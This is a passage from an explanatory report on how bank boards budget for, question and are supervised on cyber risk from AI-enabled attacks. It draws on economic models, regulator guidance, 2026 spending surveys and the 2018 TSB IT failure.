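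A bank can also reduce what attackers gain once they have broken in. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models a defender who can pay to find weaknesses before an attack or to repair the damage faster afterwards. In the paper's simulations, faster repair could shorten a break-in without making it less likely. A report that counts only successful break-ins would show no benefit from that spending, even if customers got their services back days earlier.

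### Rare disasters and harm to others

Expected cost does not show how large the worst loss could be. A 20% annual chance of losing €10 million and a 0.1% annual chance of losing €2 billion both have an expected cost of €2 million a year, but a bank with €1.5 billion of capital would survive only the first loss. Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses from their model for this reason, and noted that a risk-averse firm should spend more than their formula gives.

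A board can set the worst outcome it will tolerate before it compares costs and benefits. If it has decided that payments must resume within 24 hours of an outage, it should look for the cheapest reliable way to achieve that, even if this costs more than it saves on average. A cost-benefit formula can then help divide the remaining money.

Firms also have reason to spend less than is best for society, because other people bear some of the harm. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) calls this underinvestment "rational". In the second row of the table, the bank counts only its own losses and spends €6.7 million. If customers and other banks stood to lose a further €100 million, raising L to €300 million, the best amount for everyone would be €8.5 million. The bank's shareholders would receive no direct return on most of the extra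 €1.8 million.

Customers might move to safer banks if they could see how much each bank spends on security, but they cannot. In *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada model, firms underinvest under these conditions even though they can try to signal their spending to clients. Spending in the model would rise to the best achievable level if the law set a minimum, or if consumer protection made firms bear losses that their clients now bear. Supervisors' letters do not directly impose either remedy, but they give directors a reason to approve spending that the firm's own profit alone would not justify.

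### Putting numbers on losses

Gordon and Loeb admitted that no simple procedure exists for estimating the chance of an attack, the firm's vulnerability or the damage. Willemson adds that there is no reason to assume either of their families of breach probability functions, S, describes any real defence. The bank's answer of €3.5 million is therefore no more reliable than the guesses used to calculate it.

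Some wrong guesses about a add little to the total cost. Suppose the bank in the second row assumes that a is 1 and spends €6.7 million, but a is actually 0.5. Its spending and remaining expected losses come to €20.5 million, compared with €19.9 million if it had known the true value and spent €9.0 million. If it had spent nothing, its expected losses would have been €60 million. Within the model, a roughly right budget is enough, and long arguments over the last half million euros are rarely worth the directors' time.

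*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) turns the model into a procedure that managers can follow without calculus. The firm estimates the cost and likelihood of a breach for each set of information and arranges the results in a grid. For each cell, it then checks whether spending another $1 million would save more than $1 million. In the paper's example of an appliance maker, a set of information worth $100 million with a 60% chance of a breach receives $4 million. An equally valuable set with an 80% chance receives only $3 million, because the first few million dollars remove most of its risk.

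FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) is a widely used method for producing such estimates. Analysts first describe one scenario, such as criminals locking the payment system. They estimate how often attackers will try, how often they will succeed and how much a successful attack would cost, including compensation, fines and lost customers. They give ranges rather than single figures, and a computer draws from those ranges thousands of times to simulate possible years. The result is a set of probabilities, such as the chance of losing more than €100 million in a year.

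For example, analysts might expect four serious attempts a year, with a 5% chance that each succeeds and an average loss of €40 million per success. The expected loss is then €8 million a year. If one success in ten costs more than €100 million, the chance of such a loss in any year is about 2%. If AI tripled the number of attempts, the expected loss would rise to €24 million a year and the chance of a loss above €100 million to about 6%.

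Directors can use the two cases to test a proposal. A measure that costs €3 million a year and halves the success rate would save €4 million in the first case and €12 million in the second, so the board can approve it without deciding which forecast is right. If it costs €6 million, the decision depends on the forecast, and the board should focus on the evidence that attacks will increase.

The simulations can make weak evidence look precise. A computer can run 100,000 simulated years using an attack rate that one analyst made up, and records of losses from before 2026 are of little use for predicting what attackers with models like Mythos will do. Directors should therefore ask to see the input ranges and who chose them. FAIR is still better than a chart that marks a risk "amber", because directors can compare a stated assumption with what happens later.

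### Insurance

The British authorities did not say what insurance they would consider appropriate. Cyber insurance usually pays some of the costs of an attack, such as investigators, lawyers, data recovery and lost income. Insurance alone does not make an attack less likely or restore a payment system, although many policies include access to specialists who can help.

An insurance policy has a limit, an amount the firm pays first, and exclusions, often for war and some state-backed attacks. If the bank in the example has a policy that pays at most €100 million, and a successful attack costs €400 million, the bank must cover at least €300 million itself. Directors should compare that amount with the bank's capital and with the cash it could raise within days, since an insurer may take months to pay. They should also ask whether the policy would pay if the attack came through a supplier, or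 through a flaw the bank knew about but had not fixed.

Insurance can weaken the case for prevention. The same policy reduces L from €200 million to €150 million, and the bank's optimal security spending in the second row of the table falls from €6.7 million to €5.7 million. A breach would still harm customers as much as before. Insurers try to counter this by requiring certain controls before they sell cover. Even so, a board should not cut its security budget just because it has bought a policy.

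Insurers also depend on their customers not all claiming at once, so they have reason to limit cover for attacks on suppliers that many firms share. Insurance may work best for medium-sized losses that the firm could have survived without it.

### What firms were spending in 2026

Surveys from the autumn differ on how much budgets grew. Jones (2026) reports in *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* that the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search found AI was the leading reason for new security spending, while overall growth was relatively modest. Muncaster (2026), in *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*, describes overall funding in the IANS findings as flat.

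In November, the staffing company ManpowerGroup found that 78% of the technology leaders it surveyed were increasing cyber security spending (WisBusiness, *Survey finds cybersecurity investments on the rise amid AI growth*, 2026). The average rise may still be small, since the 78% is a share of leaders and doesn't measure how much spending rose. ManpowerGroup also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it supplies technology staff. In the same survey, the share of leaders who said their risk strategy matched their cyber readiness fell from 77% to 72% in a year.

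Holmes reports in *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets* that large companies significantly raised planned spending on AI models that detect vulnerabilities and on systems that monitor how employees use AI. If total budgets hardly grow, some of that money has to come from other security work.

Basic security work still needs funding. The ECB's latest annual review of the banks it supervises found cyber and ICT weaknesses at 92% of them, and nearly three-quarters received poor scores (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). These results should make a director wary of a budget that puts all its growth into new AI tools. They do not show that the banks spend too little, since a bank can spend a lot on the wrong things.

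### What to buy first

The ECB and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommend much the same measures in a different order.

| Measure | ECB's letter to large banks | Australian guidance for boards |
|---|---|---|
| Patching and exposed systems | Short term | Immediate |
| AI-based defence | Short term | Medium term |
| Old systems | Structural, longer term | Short term, with extra controls until replacement |
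| Incident response and recovery | Structural, longer term | Short term |

Buch and the Australian guidance probably differ partly because they address different readers. Buch wrote to large banks, many of which have security teams that can test and supervise an AI tool. The Australian guidance also addresses small and medium-sized businesses, which may have nobody to look after such a tool. The two are closer on old systems than the table suggests, because Buch also recommended extra controls where a bank cannot replace a system.

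Both put exposed systems and known flaws first. The Gordon-Loeb model supports this order because the first money spent on a neglected area usually does the most good. Removing unused accounts or disconnecting a forgotten server costs little and closes a route that any attacker could take, with or without AI.

Recovery deserves to come earlier than the order of the ECB's headings suggests. It helps against attacks that prevention misses, including those that exploit unknown flaws. Suppose an outage costs a bank €5 million a day and better backups cut the time to rebuild from ten days to two. Each such attack would cost €40 million less, however the intruder got in. If the bank expects one every ten years, the backups would save €4 million a year on average. Backups don't stop data from being stolen, so the bank still needs prevention.

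Replacing old systems is harder to fit into the model, because Gordon and Loeb assumed that a firm can spend in small steps and gain something from each. A bank that stops after spending €20 million on a €30 million replacement still has the old system, plus an unfinished new one. The board should therefore commit to the whole project or choose another solution, and pay for extra controls on the old system in the meantime. Trimming every project by a tenth in the annual budget round is particularly bad for this kind of work.

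### AI-based defence as an investment

AI tools can search a bank's code for flaws, suggest repairs and sort through security alerts. They can find many flaws. Aldasoro and colleagues report that monthly security fixes in the Firefox browser rose sixfold after the Mythos announcement. But the firms in the FCA's September review had already found more flaws than they could deal with. Their main shortage was the capacity to deal with them, which a better search tool would not have increased.

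Suppose a bank learns of 120 flaws a month and can repair only that many. If a new AI scanner finds another 60 each month, the backlog of known flaws grows by 720 in a year unless the bank also pays for more repairs. Knowing about the extra flaws lets the bank repair the worst first, but the next €1 million may do more good if spent on engineers and test systems than on more scanning.

Running costs can also surprise a board. Aldasoro and colleagues write that defence may require increasing spending on computing power, because a defender has to protect every system all the time while an attacker needs only one way in. They estimate that a full attack with Mythos Preview costs $5,000–10,000. At that price, a bank that simulated one attack a month on each of 50 systems would pay $3–6 million a year, or $0.6–1.2 million with models that cost a fifth as much. Prices change quickly, so directors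 should ask for the yearly cost at the expected level of use, and what would happen if prices or usage doubled.

Connecting the tools a bank already has may matter more than buying new ones. *The Adversarial Discount* concludes that the decisive factor is how a defender combines information, not how much it invests in capability. For example, one system may record an unusual login while another records an unusual request to a customer database. Neither event would justify an alarm alone, but together they might reveal an intruder. Aldasoro and colleagues also cite research that found firms were more resilient when they both used AI tools and developed their own AI, which suggests that a bank needs some in-house skill to get the full benefit.

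The market for these tools is unsettled. Shares in several cyber security companies fell sharply after the Mythos announcement, which many observers took as a sign that investors expected existing products to become obsolete. Aldasoro and colleagues raise the more cheerful possibility that firms will need fewer outside products because AI strengthens their own teams. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) extends the Gordon-Loeb model to several periods and finds that a technological shift could reduce the optimal level of spending. Boards might reasonably prefer one-year contracts to five-year ones, but uncertainty about the market is a poor reason to postpone patching or backups, which the bank will need whichever tools succeed.

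A bank's own AI agents also need defending, and the business case for them should include that cost. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models the defence needed for each unit of AI in use as √(λθ) − 1, where λ is the size of the loss from a breach and θ is the capability of the AI. If λθ is below 1, the firm spends nothing on this defence. If λθ rises from 4 to 9, the defence needed per unit doubles from 1 to 2. The direction matters more than the exact numbers. An upgrade to a more capable agent may increase the security bill before it brings in any extra income.

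Majumdar and Chavan prove that a defender will eventually block every attack in a fixed, finite set if tests always have some chance of finding each unblocked attack, repairs work, and later updates do not undo them. With 1,000 possible attacks and at least a 10% chance of finding each unblocked one in every round of testing, 100 rounds are enough to block them all with 95% probability. Doubling the chance to 20% halves the number of rounds. If the bank keeps giving its agent new tools and longer tasks, however, the set of possible attacks keeps growing and the defence may never be complete. Testing therefore needs a yearly budget rather than a single payment before launch.

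### Paying for speed and stability

Money can ease the conflict between fast patching and stable systems. Suppose 240 patches arrive each month and a bank can properly test and install only 150. Ordering staff to work faster would reduce the risk of attack but increase the risk of outages. If the bank paid for more test systems, automated checks and a reliable way to reverse a bad update, it could install all 240 without taking more risk with each one.

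Buch suggested change procedures that allow fast repairs "while maintaining operational stability". The British authorities also wanted firms to repair flaws faster, using automation where appropriate, while controlling the operational risks of doing so.

Boards can set limits on both unrepaired flaws and outages. For example, a bank's board might require managers to repair 95% of critical flaws in internet-facing systems within five days, while allowing no more than four hours of unplanned outage from updates per quarter. If the board sets only the repair target, managers have an incentive to skip tests. If it sets only the outage limit, they have an incentive to delay patches. When managers report that they cannot meet both, the board has to provide more capacity, reduce the number of systems or accept more of one risk.

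### Small firms

CPO Magazine reports that the ECB has told banks, including small lenders, that they must prepare for AI-driven attacks, and that it considers investment the most important element of that preparation. Some defences have a high minimum cost, so small firms cannot simply buy a smaller version of everything a large bank has. For example, keeping one analyst on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people, allowing for holidays and illness. At €100,000 each, they cost at least €500,000 a year, whether the firm has 50 computers or 50,000.

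Gordon and Loeb noted that fixed costs like this widen the range of cases in which a firm should invest nothing. The analysts cost less than 1% of a bank's expected loss of €60 million, but half of a payment company's expected loss of €1 million. The 37% rule no longer applies to the payment company because it assumes no new fixed costs. Yet the payment company may be less able to survive a successful attack.

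Small firms can often share the cost by hiring a company that monitors many clients' networks. They can also use cloud software that the supplier patches, and run fewer systems themselves. A director should find out what the monitoring company is allowed to do overnight. If it can only send an email, the firm still needs someone to respond. Sharing also recreates the problem of common suppliers, since an attacker who breaks into the monitoring company may be able to reach all of its clients. The firm should therefore spend part of the saving on backups that the company cannot delete.

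## How can directors who are not specialists challenge what they are told?

The estimates behind a security budget usually come from the managers who will spend the money. Most directors cannot inspect a network or read code, but they can ask what an estimate leaves out and who has checked it, and compare it with what managers told them last quarter.

### What APRA found

In late 2025, APRA reviewed a selected group of the largest banks, insurers and pension trustees. It found that their boards were keenly interested in what AI could do for productivity and customer service, but many were still developing the technical literacy to challenge managers about its risks.

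APRA did not say how many boards it meant, so "many" could mean a third of them or nearly all. The review also took place before Mythos and dealt mainly with the firms' own use of AI, so it is only indirect evidence of how well directors understand AI-enabled attacks. Still, a board that struggles to question managers about the firm's own tools will probably struggle with attackers' tools too.

Directors who lack technical literacy struggle to notice what a board paper omits. Suppose managers report that an AI tool sorted 97% of last month's insurance claims correctly. A director who thinks of the tool as ordinary software may not realise that a supplier's update can change how the model behaves, and so may not ask who retests it after each update. APRA saw firms make the same mistake when they treated AI risk as "just another technology".

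APRA also found that boards relied too much on vendors' presentations and summaries, and did not look closely enough at risks such as unpredictable model behaviour. A vendor wants to make a sale, so it will show its best results. Even an honest vendor knows its product better than it knows the bank, and may not know what would happen to the bank's payments if the product failed on payday.

A director who can't judge a tool would normally turn to the risk and internal audit teams. Many of these teams lacked the skills to assess AI, particularly agents, automated decisions and AI-written code, and their checks often came after the tools were introduced. They also tended to check a sample at a single moment, so the findings of a March audit may not apply once the supplier changes the model in April. In such a firm, the board may hear only the business's opinion despite having three lines of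 defence, because the risk team and the auditors lack the means to contradict it.

Wood (2026), in *Regulator says AI threat has worsened and governance still lags*, reports that APRA's chair, John Lonsdale, said two of the regulator's three concerns about AI had escalated by November.

### Four questions, and the evidence to ask for

The August guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and the country's directors' institute contains four "threshold questions" for boards to discuss with management:

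- How vulnerable is the organisation to AI-enabled attacks?
- Where could minor weaknesses in its systems and suppliers combine into a major incident?
- Does it have control over its cyber security fundamentals?
- Can it keep operating during a serious incident?

Managers can answer all four questions with general reassurance, so the narrower questions listed under each are more useful. Under the first question, directors ask which parts of the business would be most exposed if attackers used frontier models to search the whole business for weaknesses. In a useful answer, managers name a system, such as the old loan ledger, and explain what an intruder could do with it.

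The second question also covers suppliers, including their own suppliers and any foreign ownership or control. Directors use the third to ask whether the firm is putting off repairs because it considers the flaws minor. Managers should be able to produce a list showing who agreed to each delay and when. If they have no list, they may be postponing repairs without anyone having decided to accept the risk.

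For the fourth, directors ask whether the firm could still detect and respond to an attack that took hours instead of days. They also ask whether it has updated and tested its continuity plans for such an attack, since a plan that assumes the crisis team will meet the next morning would fail.

After their June and July roundtables, APRA and ASIC paired questions with the evidence that would support an answer. The questions came from participants and are examples, so firms do not have to use them.

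| Area | Questions for the board | Evidence of preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Has the firm made the main shutdown, recovery and communication decisions in advance, and tested them under pressure? | Clear authority, crisis exercises, and signs that frontier AI has influenced risk appetite, governance or investment |
| Cyber fundamentals | Can staff find, rank and fix critical flaws fast enough? Has the firm tested recovery against faster attacks? | Tested backups, strong login controls, effective monitoring, and repairs within acceptable times |
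| Dependencies | Which providers support critical operations, and what happens if a shared one fails? | Maps of dependencies, tested fallbacks, and clear responsibilities between firm and provider |
| Collective resilience | Does the firm work with others on shared risks, within competition law? | Participation in information sharing, joint exercises and common plans |

The right-hand column helps non-specialists because much of it lists things that either exist or do not. A director needs no technical training to ask for the date and result of the last full backup test. Directors can check one item in their own minutes by looking for a decision on spending or risk appetite that they changed because of frontier AI. If they find none after a year of briefings, the briefings have probably not affected how they run the firm.

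Some of the evidence still requires judgement. An "acceptable" repair time could be three days or 60, and the board has to set the number itself.

### One question and two answers

Suppose a director asks how fast the bank fixes critical flaws. The manager gives an accurate but weak answer: staff fixed 95% of them within the ten-day limit last quarter, against a target of 90%, and the measure is green.

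A strong answer from the same bank would begin with the total. Staff learned of 360 critical flaws during the quarter and fixed 320 within ten days. They missed the limit on 16, and managers granted extensions for the other 24. The bank's 95% figure leaves out those 24 and is therefore 320 out of 336. When they are included, the bank fixed 89% on time and missed its target.

The strong answer would also describe the 40 flaws that staff did not fix within ten days. Nine were in systems that customers reach over the internet, and the oldest had been open for 140 days because a supplier had not produced a patch. An outside tester had rechecked 50 completed repairs and found that three had not worked. The manager would then ask the board to choose between taking the supplier's system offline at night and paying for extra controls around it.

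Directors can tell the two answers apart by asking, "How many flaws does the 95% leave out, and where are they?" They would ask the same kind of question about a report on late loan repayments that excluded renegotiated loans. A manager who has studied the exceptions can answer in a minute, but one who has to find out may have been tracking the percentage rather than the flaws.

Directors can ask how staff know that a repair worked. The Australian Signals Directorate wants firms to verify every repair and to set repair deadlines according to a flaw's severity and exposure. A single ten-day limit for all critical flaws would not follow this advice because it ignores exposure.

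Directors can't reliably judge managers by how confidently or clearly they speak, so the board can ask someone outside the IT department to pick five security flaws and trace each from discovery to repair. Managers also learn which questions to expect, so directors should sometimes pick a different measure or ask to see the raw list of flaws.

Regulators may later want proof that directors questioned management. The law firm Ashurst advises Australian boards to ask management challenging questions and to make sure that reports and minutes show they did. This could encourage directors to ask questions just to have them recorded. Minutes are more convincing if they show that an answer led the board to change a deadline, refuse an extension or ask for a test.

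### What TSB's board was told

The failure of a computer project at the British bank TSB in 2018 is unusually well documented because a law firm and the regulators both investigated what the directors knew. The failure was not caused by an attack, but the board had to rely on managers and a supplier to decide whether complex technology was ready, much as boards rely on managers to judge whether a firm's defences are adequate.

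TSB had 5.2 million customers and ran on systems rented from its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell bought it in 2015, TSB planned to move to a new platform built by Sabadell's IT subsidiary, SABIS. The move was due in November 2017. In October, the executives presented a new plan under which TSB would be ready by mid-March 2018, about four months late.

A law firm commissioned by TSB's board concluded that the directors had asked "a number of pertinent questions" about the bank's IT project but had left out some "common sense challenges", according to the BBC's *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*. For example, parts of the project were as much as seven months behind, but the directors did not ask how it could finish only four months late, a question that required no technical knowledge.

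The pace of testing gave another reason for doubt. In September 2017, an outside consultancy calculated that, at the current rate, TSB would need 23 weeks, until the end of February, to pass a reduced set of 38,848 tests. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) shows that the new plan contained slightly more tests, 39,278, but aimed to finish most of them by the end of December. The plan did not explain why its assumptions were reasonable.

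The risk team nevertheless called the assumptions reasonable, and internal audit found them satisfactory overall. But the risk team had only observed workshops and read documents, and the auditors had not tested whether SABIS could repair defects quickly enough. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that nobody appeared to have discussed such limits with the board at crucial moments. Directors could have asked both teams what they had not checked.

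At a meeting on 10 April 2018, less than two weeks before the move, the executives' signed statements of readiness were all incomplete. The directors did not challenge this. They said they needed an overall assessment of whether the testing was adequate, and were told they would get it on 18 April, the day they were to decide on the move. They also agreed to give up the bank's fallback, a contractual right to a copy of the Lloyds system. They could have asked why the bank should give this up before they had the assessment.

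The board received a 972-page memo for its 18 April meeting. Four of the 12 readiness statements were still missing, but the board set up a sub-committee that could approve the move once executives had dealt with the remaining problems. The BBC reports that the platform had more than 2,000 testing defects when it went live, while the board knew of about 800.

TSB's directors did not know about the most damaging shortcut. The bank had planned to test the performance of its two data centres working together, but its IT department accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one. Staff considered this a purely technical matter and did not document the decision or escalate it. Errors in the way the two centres worked together later locked customers out of online and mobile banking.

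The board also relied on a second-hand assurance about the supplier. SABIS had written a letter expressing confidence that the platform was ready, and the chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, told the board that it could rely on SABIS's confirmation. The letter was not in the board papers. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) describes parts of the letter as statements of good intention or expectation. A director who had asked to see it could have noticed, without knowing anything about data centres, that SABIS was partly describing what it expected to work rather than what it had tested.

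TSB moved its customers over the weekend of 20–22 April. Up to 1.9 million people could not bank online, some for weeks, and TSB did not return to normal until December. The Bank of England announced in 2022 that the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority had fined TSB £48.65 million, and that TSB had paid customers £32.7 million in redress. The BBC put the total cost at £330 million. According to the Bank of England, Abarca paid a fine of £81,620 because he had not obtained enough assurance from SABIS before giving his own to the board.

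The board disputed parts of the law firm's review. TSB (2019) pointed out that the directors had relied on nine successful rehearsals and early launches, a trial with more than 1,600 employees, and written and oral assurances from suppliers. Outside experts had also judged the project's governance rigorous. Paul Pester, the former chief executive, told the BBC that the board would never have gone ahead if it had known about the testing shortcut.

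The directors have a point about the data centres. Asking which planned tests the bank had dropped might have exposed the shortcut, but staff who saw no risk in it might not have mentioned it. The directors also received hundreds of pages of warnings and, unlike the reviewers, did not know which one would turn out to matter. But they could have questioned the timetable, the missing statements and the limits of the auditors' work using information they already had or could easily have requested. Even if better questions had not revealed the fault, they might have delayed the move, which would have left more time to find it.

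### Decisions to take before a crisis

A board has little time to ask questions during a fast attack, so it has to make some decisions in advance. Participants in the Australian roundtables wanted boards to settle who has authority, what the firm restores first, what it tells customers and how far it relies on suppliers. They thought weaknesses in these arrangements could be as disruptive as weak technical controls.

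The most urgent decision is who may shut systems down. Suppose an analyst sees an intruder approaching a bank's payment system at two in the morning. Disconnecting the system would stop the intruder, but it would also stop card payments for a million customers. If only the chief operating officer can approve this, and it takes 40 minutes to reach them, the intruder may get in first.

The board could let the duty manager disconnect payments for up to two hours without asking anyone. It should also make clear that nobody will lose their job over a reasonable false alarm, because a manager who fears dismissal will probably wait for certainty. This will cause an occasional unnecessary outage, and the board should decide how many it will accept.

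Directors can set the order of recovery by deciding which services customers need most, for example by putting card payments and salaries before new loans. Managers then have to check whether the technology allows that order. Payments may not work until staff have rebuilt the system that checks employees' logins, so that system may have to come first. The board should also decide how sure it needs to be that the intruder has gone before services reconnect, because restoring quickly from an infected backup could let the attacker back in.

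Exercises show whether these decisions work. After two June meetings with the heads of pension funds, APRA (2026) reported that crisis exercises often reveal problems with governance, delegation and communication that may not show up in documents. For example, two executives might each believe the other has authority to call the regulator, or the emergency phone list might be stored on the system the attackers have locked. The evidence is the experience of a few chief executives, not a measurement, but the claim is plausible because a written plan cannot show whether people have read it.

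TSB's crisis shows why rehearsals should cover several channels failing at once and involve suppliers. The bank's early launches had tested how it handled limited failures, but never a failure of several channels together. When the website and app stopped working, customers turned to branches and call centres, which could not cope. Callers waited up to 90 minutes, and fraud attempts reached 70 times their usual level. The Prudential Regulation Authority concluded that rehearsals involving TSB, its supplier SABIS and SABIS's own suppliers could have revealed that their incident procedures did not work together.

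A bank that wants to learn from a cyber exercise should invite its main suppliers and include more than one failure. The scenario can also make a key person unavailable, for example by supposing that the chief executive is on a long flight. A tabletop discussion tests people's decisions but not the backups, so staff also need to rebuild a real system and time it. Even then, people may behave differently under real pressure.

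### Who should hold the knowledge?

Slaughter and May, the law firm that reviewed TSB's failure, wrote in 2026 that some boards delegate detailed cyber oversight to an audit or risk committee, while others add non-executives with technical expertise. Boards can also hire outside advisers or try to improve every member's understanding.

The best argument for a specialist director is that some questions occur only to people who know the subject. Someone who had run a bank's data centres might have asked TSB's executives whether they had tested both centres together under full load. A specialist can also tell when a manager is using jargon to avoid a question. Unlike a consultant, a specialist director has a vote. This argument does not depend on whether firms with such directors suffer fewer breaches.

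But a specialist's knowledge may be narrow or out of date. A former technology chief who retired in 2023 has never dealt with an AI model that can attack a network by itself. Slaughter and May warns that relying too heavily on one "cyber expert" can narrow the board's engagement, even though every director remains accountable. Managers may also persuade the specialist in private before the meeting, leaving the other directors seeing no reason to object.

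A technology committee spreads the work over several people and gives them time that the full board lacks. It can spend three hours on overdue patches, meet security staff without the chief executive and act faster in an incident. TSB's audit committee had this role and saw some of the danger. In November 2017, its members worried about the number of tasks running in parallel, the lack of spare time in the plan, and whether a move in March was possible.

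A board committee can help only if its doubts reach the full board in a form that affects the decision. A summary such as "the committee reviewed progress and noted some concerns" rarely influences the decision. Directors outside the committee may also assume that a subject with its own committee no longer needs their attention.

Outside advisers can offer current knowledge because they see attacks and projects at many firms. They also have less reason than managers to defend past decisions. A small firm that can't attract a specialist director can still pay for a few days of expert review before a major decision, when it probably needs expertise most.

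Consultants wrote more than 40 reports on TSB's project, and the board had its own advisers to help it ask the right questions when it approved the new plan and when it approved the move. But the law firm's review found that the board took no independent advice on the project as a whole and appointed no advisers with a suitable mandate, according to Computer Weekly's *TSB programme pulled apart in report on IT meltdown*. Reports on parts of a project may not tell directors whether the whole is ready. A board should therefore put its real question in the contract, such as "Would you go ahead on this date?", and have the adviser answer it directly.

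The argument for educating every director is that they all vote. Directors who understand the basics can question the specialist as well as the managers, and the board keeps its knowledge when one person resigns or misses a meeting. Cyber decisions also involve customers, money and legal duties, which other directors may understand better than the specialist. Slaughter and May notes that guidance on Britain's corporate governance code asks directors to understand enough to challenge constructively, but does not ask for deep technical expertise.

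Training every director takes time, and most will still not know enough afterwards to spot a fault like the one in TSB's tests. The pension fund heads at the June meetings also said high-quality education was a challenge. A short course may do harm if it makes directors confident enough to stop asking for help.

A large bank probably needs basic knowledge in every director, at least one specialist, and an adviser for unusual decisions, because each covers a weakness in another. A small firm might manage with trained directors and an adviser. In both cases, directors may defer to whoever knows most. The Prudential Regulation Authority drew a related lesson from TSB, that a firm should not rely on one person for the expertise to manage its outsourcing risks.

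The chair can make directors less likely to defer to the specialist by asking the specialist to speak last, after the others have committed to a view. Before a vote, the chair can also ask a director with no technical background to explain the proposal and its main risk. If that director can say only that the specialist is happy with it, the board is not ready to vote.

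## How do supervisors test what a board understands?

Supervisors judge a board's understanding of frontier AI from indirect evidence, since none of them sets directors an exam on it. They check a director's career before the appointment, read the board's papers, question its members and watch how the firm copes with a simulated attack. Firms can rehearse for much of this. Most of the examples here come from the euro area because it has the most elaborate system.

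### The check at appointment

When one of the largest euro-area banks appoints a director, the ECB and the national supervisor assess whether the candidate is fit and proper. They consider the candidate's experience, reputation, conflicts of interest and available time, as well as collective suitability, meaning whether the board as a whole would have the knowledge it needs. The bank makes its own assessment first and submits a questionnaire and the candidate's CV. Supervisors interview future chairs and chief executives of banking groups, and may interview other candidates if the documents leave doubts. British regulators approve only the directors who hold senior manager roles, such as the chair, and leave firms to assess the rest.

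Since 1 March 2024, the euro-area assessment has explicitly covered ICT and security risk. The ECB's *New policy for more bank board expertise on ICT and security risks* (2024) attributes the change to gaps that supervisors had found in boards' collective knowledge during their routine work. The policy sets a minimum level of knowledge for every member and suggests that at least one non-executive have five years' practical experience. It also covers the heads of risk management, compliance and internal audit, on whom directors rely when they cannot judge a tool themselves.

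The ECB decides case by case, with no set pass mark, considering the bank's size, its exposure to ICT risk and the position the candidate would hold. If the only technologist among a large online bank's non-executives retires and the bank nominates a fourth lawyer, the ECB could object that the board no longer has the knowledge it needs, even if the lawyer is suitable as an individual. It might not object if a small lender with simple systems replaced its technologist with someone who has three years' experience.

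The ECB rarely refuses a candidate outright, partly because banks tend to withdraw those who seem likely to fail. More often it approves the candidate but attaches a condition, an obligation or a non-binding recommendation. For example, it may make approval conditional on the candidate completing a course in cyber risk within six months, or oblige the bank to report on the new director's training. A course makes sense for someone who has never dealt with ICT risk, but the certificate mainly shows that they attended.

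Supervisors can check a candidate's work history more easily than their ability, so the assessment favours people whose knowledge shows on a CV. An insurance executive who spent last year leading her firm's recovery from a ransomware attack might ask better questions about backups than someone who managed data centres for ten years, but only the data centre manager meets the five-year threshold.

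The assessment also goes out of date quickly. A director whom the ECB approved in March 2024 was assessed two years before Anthropic announced Mythos. Supervisors can reassess a director when important new facts about that person emerge, but the release of a new AI model doesn't count as one. Keeping directors' knowledge current therefore depends on the yearly training that the ECB recommends as good practice.

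The EU is revising the rules behind these assessments. The European Banking Authority, or EBA (2026), and its counterpart for securities markets, ESMA, consulted from February to May on new joint guidelines for assessing directors and other key staff. The changes include mandatory assessments of finance chiefs and heads of control functions, according to *Consultation paper on the review of the Joint ESMA and EBA Guidelines*, a note from Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV. The draft would also require EU branches of foreign banks to assess the people who direct the branch and its control functions, according to Simmons & Simmons' *ESMA and the EBA consult on draft suitability Guidelines under CRD6*.

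The law firm PwC Legal explains that, alongside the guidelines, the EBA drafted common standards for the suitability questionnaires, CVs and internal assessments that large institutions submit. Uniform forms make it easier to compare candidates in different countries, but they don't show whether a candidate could tell a good patching report from a bad one.

### Do directors have enough time?

A director with little time for the bank will struggle to keep up with a threat that changes every few months. Supervisors therefore ask candidates how many days a year they will give to the bank and to each of their other positions. The ECB's *Report on declared time commitment of non-executive directors in the SSM*, published in February 2026, collects the answers from 4,200 assessments between early 2022 and early 2025. (The SSM, or Single Supervisory Mechanism, is the joint system of the ECB and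 national supervisors.)

Non-executives declared an average of 28 days a year for their role at the bank, up from 22.2 in the ECB's 2019 report. Individual answers ranged from 10 to 60 days. Directors of entities with more than €100 billion in assets averaged 52.7 days. For chairs, the report gives an average of 64.2 days in one place and 56.9 in another, so the exact figures may not be reliable.

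Suppose a director has 28 days a year for the role and attends seven board meetings, each taking three days including travel and preparation. That leaves seven days for committee work, training, talking to staff and reading about anything new. A two-day course on cyber risk would use more than a quarter of those seven days.

Directors need spare time to deal with a crisis. The directors in the sample held four directorships on average, including unpaid ones and several within the same group, and declared 195.5 days a year for all their positions. In a year of about 220 working days, that leaves fewer than 25. A serious attack on one of their firms could use those up in a month, and a flaw in a shared supplier might affect two of their firms at once.

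EU law limits a director of a significant bank to four non-executive posts, or to one executive and two non-executive posts. Several posts in one group can count as one, and posts in mainly non-commercial organisations do not count. These exceptions help explain how 1.3% of the non-executives could hold more than 15 directorships. Complying with the limit is not enough for the ECB, which may ask a candidate with many posts for more information.

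Candidates reported these figures themselves while seeking approval, and the ECB warns that the figures may not reflect the time directors actually spend. The ECB also sees signs of progress. In 2018, it attached conditions, obligations or recommendations about time to the approval of around one in five non-executives it assessed. In 2024, less than 10% of all the provisions it attached to approvals concerned time. Because the first figure is a share of directors and the second is a share of provisions, they do not show how much the problem shrank.

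Even accurate figures for directors' time would only show whether they had the opportunity to learn. A director who spends 50 days a year on a bank may devote all of them to lending. A low figure is more informative, because a director who spends only ten days a year on the bank can hardly have followed its cyber risk closely.

### Interviews, minutes and board meetings

After the appointment, a Joint Supervisory Team (JST) of ECB and national staff supervises each large euro-area bank. The team talks to directors, particularly the chairs of the risk and audit committees, and reads board papers and minutes. Its view of the board contributes to the annual review in which the ECB scores each bank's risks and governance.

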